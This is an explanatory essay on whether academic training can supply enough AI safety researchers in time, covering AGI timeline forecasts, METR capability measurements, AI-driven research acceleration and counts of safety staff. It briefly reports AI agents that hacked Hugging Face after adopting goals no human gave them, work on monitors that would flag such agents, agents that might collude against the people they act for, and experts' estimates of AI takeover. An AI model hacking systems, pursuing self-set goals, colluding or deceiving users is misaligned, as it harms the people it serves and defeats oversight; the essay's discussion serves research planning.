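# Can universities train enough AI safety researchers in time?

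## The argument and its premises

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Capabilities research, a much larger field, aims to make AI systems able to do more. In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to fellow mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes the goal of safety research as AI that people can understand from the inside and steer predictably, and that produces good outcomes when many systems interact with people and each other.

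The daily work varies a great deal. One researcher might spend a week reading transcripts. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine recounts that investigators relied on readable text in which the agents had reasoned about how to hack the site. A researcher on such a case might mark the line where an agent first adopted a goal that no human had given it, then test whether an automatic monitor would have raised an alarm there.

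Another might spend the week on a question in logic about two programs that can read each other's source code before each decides whether to cooperate. One design, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate too. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other first. A practical version can search only proofs up to some fixed length, and how high that limit must be for the programs to cooperate remains an open problem. As a first step, Levine proposes writing two such programs, running the search, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. The answer bears on whether AI agents will be able to make deals with one another, or to collude against the people they act for.

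The second job needs somebody who has studied mathematical logic, which people usually do at university. Universities train researchers in stages. A bachelor's degree supplies the groundwork, which for this field usually means mathematics, programming and some machine learning. A master's adds specialised courses and often a first supervised piece of research. In a doctorate, the student works for years under a supervisor on an unsolved problem, and should finish able to find the next problem alone. A postdoctoral post is a temporary research job in which the new doctor builds an independent record. A faculty member runs a research group and supervises the next doctoral students. People on this route can often do useful research partway through the doctorate, but they seldom become research leads, able to choose problems and direct others, until some time after it.

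### Five premises and a conclusion

Some people who worry about advanced AI want universities to expand this route at once. Their argument has five premises.

1. Advanced AI may arrive soon.
2. AI safety research needs many more researchers than it has.
3. Academic training can supply them before the deadline.
4. Training people now does more good than spending the same effort on direct work, meaning the research itself.
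5. Human researchers will still matter when the trainees are ready.

Therefore expanding academic training is urgent.

The deadline is the date after which a newly trained researcher's work can no longer affect the outcome. It may differ from the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work, arrives. The deadline falls before AGI if developers settle the important design choices early, and after it if people can still correct mistakes once AGI exists. Forecasts of AGI range from a couple of years to several decades away.

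80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, makes the case for premises 2 and 4. On the need for people, it points out that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. It also reports that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, so posts can be hard to fill, especially senior ones. More graduates would ease this shortage only if they resembled the few applicants employers already compete for.

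Premise 2 also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of published papers through 2023, found that safety research was growing quickly but was still a tiny part of AI research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post built on rough estimates, also counted academics in neighbouring areas. It put their contribution at least on the same order as that of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the dedicated field. The author had high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in the figures. If even the rough conclusion holds, premise 2 should be weakened to the claim that the field may need people to change what they work on more than it needs new people.

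80,000 Hours supports premise 4 by arguing that fieldbuilding has a multiplier effect, because an hour spent bringing others into the field can enable many hours of direct work. Its example is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join, the team can claim the equivalent of about 100 careers. That result depends entirely on the 10%, which is an assumption. At 1%, the team can claim ten careers, not far above its own staff of seven. 80,000 Hours also counts itself among the fieldbuilders, so it has a stake in the answer. BlueDot teaches courses rather than degrees, and a professor who guides a handful of doctoral students for years gets a much smaller multiplier per hour, although each student may learn much more.

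Premise 4 also separates training from direct work more sharply than universities do. As 80,000 Hours notes, an academic can spend most of the working week on research and still train dozens of students over a career. Supervising a thesis on AI safety is also partly direct work. The trade-off is therefore limited to the time experienced researchers spend on beginners who are not yet producing research, and the money that could have hired someone who already does.

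Premises 1 and 3 are in tension, because an earlier deadline strengthens the case for hurrying but weakens the case that a slow route can help at all. Suppose the training lag, the time from deciding to train someone to that person's first useful research, is six years. This figure is illustrative, and probably too long for students who do good work before they graduate.

| Years until the deadline | Useful years if training starts now | Useful years if it starts a year later | Share lost by waiting |
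|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | nothing to lose |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | all of it |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | a quarter |
| 30 | 24 | 23 | about 4% |

Training researchers becomes more urgent as the deadline approaches, but that urgency disappears once the deadline falls within the lag. Somebody who expects AGI in thirty years has good reason to train researchers but little reason to rush, while somebody who is sure it will arrive in five has no reason to choose this route, despite the need to hurry. Training is most urgent if AGI arrives in a fairly narrow range of years between these two. A shorter lag moves that range closer to the present, so the length of training matters as much as any forecast. Because nobody knows which row of the table is correct, a funder has to weigh all of them.

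### A question for funders and a question for students

"Expand academic training" can be advice to universities and funders about how many places to pay for, or advice to a student about whether to start a doctorate, and it can be right for one but not the other. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, separated the two in the comments on PabloAMC's *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), a forum post that urged the field to become a respected academic discipline. Byrnes agreed that universities have talent and resources worth steering towards safety. But he thought it much less clear that any particular person would get more done as a graduate student than as an employee of a nonprofit, and he strongly expected the opposite.

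A funder can pay for many places knowing that some graduates will arrive too late, and the spending can still be worthwhile if the deadline turns out to be distant. A student has one career and compares the doctorate with the other options available. The doctorate may therefore be a poor choice for someone with a job offer from a good safety team, even if universities should double their places, and a good choice for someone who has no such offer but has a supervisor working on the right problems, even if expansion is poor policy.

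The policy question also depends on what the money buys. Byrnes suspected that a university given an endowed chair in AGI safety would happily take the money, let its professors carry on as before, and mention AGI safety in its press releases. He was more comfortable with funding a named professor's project, because a funder can judge that on its merits against projects elsewhere. His suspicion about endowed chairs is a guess without data behind it, but if he is right, premise 3 could fail even with enough time, because the places could fill up with students who go on to study something else.

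### The early dispute over universities

Doubts about universities are about as old as the field. The Singularity Institute (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded around 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked outside academia from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, argued in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that the institute would benefit from publishing in them. A list of counter-arguments, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, had appeared by December 2011. According to the list, articles on websites seemed to have had more readers and more effect than the same authors' journal papers. Journal papers also took time, money and expertise, and reviewers disliked novelty.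 It was easier to influence academics who had already established themselves.

The fullest early argument took place in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three friendly critics: Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary, and the edited transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

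Karnofsky held that the problem was far too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. It had to "become a field like string theory", with a large and decentralised community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky did not expect such progress. He said that people who proposed designs for safe AI did not then attack their own designs, as specialists in computer security routinely do. Steinhardt answered that his doctoral adviser scolded him all the time for failing to criticise his own ideas, which is some evidence that universities teach self-criticism. Karnofsky added that people say foolish things about any subject before it becomes a field, and get smarter once it has some standing. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, since all the examples of academics' failings came from the one subject whose standards were in dispute.

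Yudkowsky's other objection was about time, and the critics had a weaker answer to it. He said he would have liked the string-theory plan much better if he could picture how everyone could learn to build a safe AGI without somebody having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that governments and scientists had in the past agreed to hold back dangerous technologies until they were ready. Such an agreement would allow more time, but it would not make academia faster.

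Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also discussed Premise 5. Karnofsky thought many of the hardest safety problems would be best solved later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might go too fast to leave time for that, and that AI able to help that much might not itself be safe.

The two camps differed less in practice than in argument. Muehlhauser said that he spent much of his own working day engaging academics, and that the two sides might disagree about which academics to approach. Nate Soares, his successor, posting as So8res, expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream".

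By 2022 the case for universities rested more on quality. PabloAMC granted that academia is slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, but argued that publishing forces researchers to produce concrete results and that universities provide mentoring. In the comments, Simon Skade answered that academia might solve the problem in a hundred years, "but we need it in 10". Byrnes added that much of the progress in one branch of interpretability, the study of how AI systems represent concepts internally, had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Jaime Sevilla replied that two of the best-known interpretability methods, SHAP and LIME, came from academia. Sevilla also expected graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people in nonprofits, but to work mostly on irrelevant problems.

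Academic opinion has since moved much closer to Karnofsky's prediction. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and reports no shortage of students. But the objection about time has grown stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Much of the work has moved to companies and nonprofits, which have more computing power and fewer delays. The article argues that the field gave up outside scrutiny and public trust as a result, and came to depend on a small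 circle of funders and friends. This is a reason to involve universities that has little to do with how many researchers they train.

Levine avoids part of the old dispute over how developed a problem must be before academics can work on it. In 2013 Yudkowsky believed that MIRI would have to at least half solve a problem first, while Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough. Levine ends each section of the invitation with at least one precisely stated open problem, chosen so that a working mathematician with no background in AI safety can start on it. It is not yet known whether solving these problems would make any deployed system safer. But most of the people Levine is addressing already have doctorates, so their training lag could be months.

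## How much time there may be

Whether new researchers can be ready in time depends on the deadline, but forecasters rarely predict it. They usually predict when AGI will arrive, or when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems can build better AI without human researchers. The blogger thezvi lists other dates that people mean by "timelines" in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. No research can matter after that, so it is the latest the deadline could be.

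AI would probably automate AI research before reaching AGI, because the research takes a narrower set of skills. A system could design and train new models without being good at law or medicine. But the gap might be short. A company could use such a system to develop a more capable successor, and thezvi expects this process, known as recursive self-improvement, to lead quickly to AI that does nearly everything better than people.

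### Why the deadline is a date of its own

Safety research helps only once it is used, so it has to be finished early enough for others to check it and for AI companies to adopt it. Suppose a company plans to hand its research over to AI systems at the end of 2027, and researchers are developing a new way to train those systems to be honest. If repeating enough of the work to trust it and then building it into a model takes nine months in total (an illustrative figure), the research has to be finished by the end of March 2027.

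Other work takes effect faster. A test that catches a model deceiving its users could lead a company to change its plans within days. The deadline therefore depends on the kind of safety research, and someone learning to run such tests has more time than someone hoping to invent a training method.

The deadline can also come after AGI, as long as people can still correct mistakes, and after automated research begins, if a company keeps people in charge of it. A slowdown in development would delay all three dates.

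### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

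METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the more common figure of four months. The horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, but only a little over threefold if it doubles every seven.

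By the spring of 2026, the best models had exceeded the range that METR's tests could measure. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the test shows that its horizon is long but not how long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

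Longer tasks are harder to measure because METR needs to know how long people take to complete them, and it had to estimate the times for some tasks that no person completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

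Each doubling may also not be an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

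More seriously, the tasks may not resemble the work that matters. They cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, and until recently most were tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, because a computer can check each attempt. Trial and error works much less well for teaching models to choose a new research direction. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

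Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with records that OpenAI and Google have released of their own AI use. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real internal tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

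Part of that gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The whole 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, so the forecasts would slip by less than two years if AI improved as fast at real work as on the benchmark. Naam also claims that AI is improving more slowly at real work, which is more damaging to the forecasts. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but the internal horizon is a much closer measure of the automation of research than a benchmark is.

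### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Growth in AI would become self-sustaining if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even without more people or chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

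The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

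METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed, however, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

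This is still some way short of self-sustaining growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control of the research and AI mostly assisted them. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only doubled. Some of that difference may be exaggeration, since the numbers come from informal polls. The rest suggests that the company's progress depends on more than how fast each person works. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

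Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, which at least partly conflicts with that analysis.

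Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone do not clearly show the speed-up either. It becomes visible only when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

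### What forecasters expect

METR's estimate changed several forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, had moved its forecasts later since publishing it. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group's definition is roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

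They reasoned that if AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then tried several ways of projecting forward. Extending the recent improvement in AI models' research taste (roughly, skill at choosing what to work on) gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027, though the date moved later when those futures also had to show a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

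Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's central figure is too high, several of the dates will change together.

The forecasts below also draw on *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of how forecasters define their terms, and on an Inc. Russia report about Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. A dash means the source gives no condition.

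| Forecaster | Date made | What arrives | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (Lee) | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Lee) | April 2026 | an automated coder, able to replace people in an AI company's coding | – | 2028 |
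| State of AI Report (Lee) | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | – | 2027 |
| OpenAI, as a target (The Indian Express) | 2026 | an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment | – | by March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | probably 2027 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher | – | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
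| Shane Legg (Inc. Russia) | November 2026 | AGI | – | 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. An automated coder needs one skill, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about AI that does nearly every kind of office work better than most professionals, at a limited cost. Someone could consistently expect the coder in 2028 and that sort of AGI much later. The panel's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, so its unconditional median would be later. The State of AI Report's forecast is the hardest to use because it gives no definition, so nobody can say in 2028 whether it came true.

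Definitions don't explain the whole difference, because Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, yet the panel's median is more than twenty years later. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment. Most of it is probably a real disagreement about whether success at clean, checkable tasks will carry over to messy ones. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, called the nature of the gap between these two kinds of task one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

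Legg raised his estimate from 50% amid a run of results in mathematics and physics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof passed a series of independent technical checks within a week, but it was written in a language that lets a computer verify each step. A result like this is weaker evidence of how well AI can do work that no computer can check.

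Recent track records favour the forecasts with earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule was to expect what they promised in six months to take between six and eighteen. OpenAI's target was 16 months away in November 2026, so the same ratio gives a range from March 2028 to late 2030, though Todd did not test the rule over periods that long.

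Forecasts have also changed a lot. Wiblin recalled in July that many experts' timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened again. A doctoral student who followed the consensus would have changed plans twice early in the degree.

### Whether 2027 is decisive

Some people now think the deadline may be only a year or so away. Luisa Rodriguez, another 80,000 Hours host, used to hedge when listeners asked whether they should move into AI safety. In late 2026 she told them to make a plan that week. She warned that if research speeds up as some experts expect, the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, and that 2027 could be the last year most people can make a difference, though she said there might be more time. Part of her evidence was that sceptics had changed their minds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, had earlier put superintelligence at least most of a decade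 away, but had recently suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made a similar case in three lectures in November, speaking for himself. He saw a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months, though he placed much of the danger later. He thought the odds of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and easily as they could. He said that no quantitative model supports any such number. His estimate is therefore the judgment of an unusually well-informed person, and others with similar knowledge disagree.

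The most urgent claims are unusual even among people who worry about these risks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the consensus timeline in that community as a few years rather than a few months, and notes that many of the community's premises remain contested outside it. Anybody who has not yet begun a degree would be too late for a deadline in 2027, but some of them could be ready for one in 2030 or later.

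### How much time a slowdown could add

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and spoke of "an extra year or two". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Christiano wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and oversight they would need to slow down sharply later. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

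Support for a slowdown does not show that one will happen. Amodei's proposal was voluntary, and a company that slows down alone mainly loses its lead. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up is weak evidence about his sincerity, since most of the period METR measured came before his proposal.

An extra year or two would matter most to someone who accepts the shortest forecasts. In late 2026, a deadline at the end of 2027 is 13 months away, so two more years would nearly triple the time left. The gain for safety also depends on what slows down. If companies stop training larger models but let researchers keep studying existing ones, human research can catch up, but a halt to all work with advanced models would hold back much of the safety research too. Even with two extra years, a student who enrolled in late 2026 would have only about three years before the deadline at the end of 2029.

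## How many researchers would be enough

Nobody knows to within a factor of two how many people now work on AI safety research, and the number needed depends on what "enough" means.

### Counting the field

The most complete public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find and estimated each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), making what he called an intuitive guess after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research. In September 2025 he counted 67 active technical organisations with about 600 FTEs, plus about 500 FTEs in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

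McAleese fitted a curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. But his own count in 2022 was about 300, which means the number doubled in three years, or grew by about 26% a year. The curve gives a lower rate because he assigned each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers since 2010. This overstates past numbers and understates growth. For 2022, the same method gives about 386 people instead of 300, and growth of only 16% a year since then.

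The 26% is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had not counted then. The true rate for those three years is probably between 16% and 26%.

Readers of the post thought the total was too low. One noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went up. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. If he keeps finding people who were working on safety all along, he has probably missed some in the current count too. This reader suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. However, part of the revision comes from the rule about present staff rather than from newly discovered people, which weakens the argument.

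Other readers questioned the counts for groups they knew. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had counted 10. The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, as were academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. McAleese accepted the point about academics. In an earlier comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had suspected that safety research was growing faster in academia than in new organisations linked to effective altruism. Some errors inflate the count. A researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 FTEs on the non-technical list thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged on it.

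For a question about universities, the most serious gap in the count is the academics it leaves out. It excludes a professor who already studies how to make models reliable, even though that professor could supervise safety students next year.

The AI companies declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they have working on safety. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. According to the column as Mint republished it, the count was generous because it included fellows on temporary contracts and treated computer security and the protection of users' mental health as safety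 work.

McAleese counts 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. The gap between this count and Glass.ai's is too large for six months of hiring to explain, so most of it must come from different definitions. Three of the companies still called Glass.ai's estimate too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number. The objection is fair because somebody who trains models may spend half the week trying to make them honest. It also means that only the companies could produce a good count, and none of them has done so.

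No recount had appeared by late April 2026, when a review of the evidence on hiring in the field listed a reliable 2026 estimate as still missing. Annual growth of 16% to 26% would have raised McAleese's estimate for technical researchers to between 700 and 760 by September 2026, but the possible undercount is larger than that year's growth.

Even an exact count of researchers would not settle premise 2, because people mean different things by "enough". Some mean that safety research grows as fast as capabilities research, some mean that employers can fill their vacancies, and some mean as many people as it takes to solve the problem.

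### Keeping pace with capabilities research

One reader of McAleese's post used company staff numbers and paper counts to guess that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. Figures for research and engineering staff appear in two later articles, Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) and Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

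| Group | Growth a year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs, fitted curve | 21% | 2010–2025 | McAleese |
| Technical safety FTEs, one count against the other | 26% | 2022–2025 | McAleese (arithmetic) |
| Research and engineering hiring across the AI sector | 23% | since 2022 | Fortune |
| Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff | 27% | since 2022 | Business Report |
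| OpenAI's research and engineering staff | 97% | since 2022 | Business Report |
| Anthropic's research and engineering staff | 152% | since 2022 | Business Report |

Safety research is growing roughly as fast as the AI sector as a whole, but much more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. If safety research grows by 25% a year and capabilities research by 35%, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher doubles in about nine years. If capabilities research grows at OpenAI's rate instead, that ratio doubles in eighteen months.

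The sector-wide rate is probably the better guide, though it measures hiring, which may grow at a different rate from the number of staff. OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly by hiring from competitors. A quarter of the researchers who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Such moves make one company bigger without adding anyone to capabilities research. The company figures also include safety researchers and engineers who build products.

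Whichever rate one picks, the number of technical AI safety researchers is small compared with OpenAI's planned hiring. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that the company plans to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. That increase, which includes sales staff, is almost six times McAleese's count of technical researchers in the whole safety field.

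Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a fellowship that places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he estimated that the number of researchers working on safety was growing by 25% a year while the leading AI companies doubled or tripled. He thinks safety researchers have to keep up so that, at every stage of development, building a safe system costs little more than building an unsafe one. A critic in the comments rejected the picture of a race, arguing that the safety staff the companies had added so far had done little to make future systems safe and that their presence had pressed many people to understate the danger.

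Even for someone who sides with Kidd, matching the growth of capabilities research is a questionable standard, because it only preserves today's ratio, and nobody has shown that 3.4% of staff, or any other share, is adequate. Some safety work also doesn't need to grow with the industry. A reliable way to detect deception might work on a hundred models as well as on one, whereas testing each new model for dangerous abilities takes more people as companies release more models.

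### Filling the vacant posts

Vacancies show whom employers would hire today, which makes them look like a more practical test, but they depend on budgets as much as on need. By this measure, a funder could create a shortage of researchers by doubling its grants, or end it by withdrawing them, without any change in how hard the problem is.

Kidd says that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations. Funders are also short of staff, with between 30 and 60 people worldwide deciding on AI safety grants. In interviews with MATS in late 2025, some of the larger employers said internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring even when they had the capacity to take people on. The field could therefore fill every post and still be much too small.

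Vacancies can also persist when there are plenty of applicants, because, as 80,000 Hours reported, few of them have what employers want.

### Solving the problem

Most people who worry about advanced AI would say that "enough" researchers means enough to make it safe. Readers of McAleese's post tried to estimate how many that might take from past projects, which ranged from the Apollo programme, which needed about 400,000 full-time equivalent workers, to the law of gravitation, which Newton worked out alone.

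The participant who offered those extremes then looked for examples in between. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has about 3,000 on site. The ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and about 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. The participant concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

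That would mean a field several times its present size, but the comparison can't justify such a number. The genome project's leaders knew what they had to read and could divide it among twenty centres. Nobody can write a similar plan for making an AI system safe when it is more capable than its makers. Apollo and Newton differ by a factor of 400,000 in headcount, and we can't decide which of them safety resembles without knowing how hard it is. Another participant argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. This is a good reason to aim above one's best guess, but it doesn't help us make that guess.

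*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate how much work is needed on alignment, the part of safety research that seeks to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended. It compares alignment with three other problems, measuring effort in person-years. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. The third is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it without solving it.

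The essay estimates that work on safety and alignment so far has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The range is wide because AI models produced the estimates and disagreed. Working from McAleese's data and further research, ChatGPT gave one range that started at about 12,000, where the higher of Claude's two ranges ended. The essay's author has a gut feeling that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out routine work that AI might take over.

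Suppose we accept all of that and assume that progress is proportional to effort. If 3,600 person-years produced 20% of the solution, the rest would take another 14,400. If 27,000 person-years produced 10%, the rest would take another 243,000. Finishing in five years would require an average of about 2,900 people in the first case and about 49,000 in the second. Finishing in ten years would require half as many. But if alignment turns out to be like P versus NP and depends on an idea that very few people are equipped to find, no number of researchers would be enough. According to the essay, this is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

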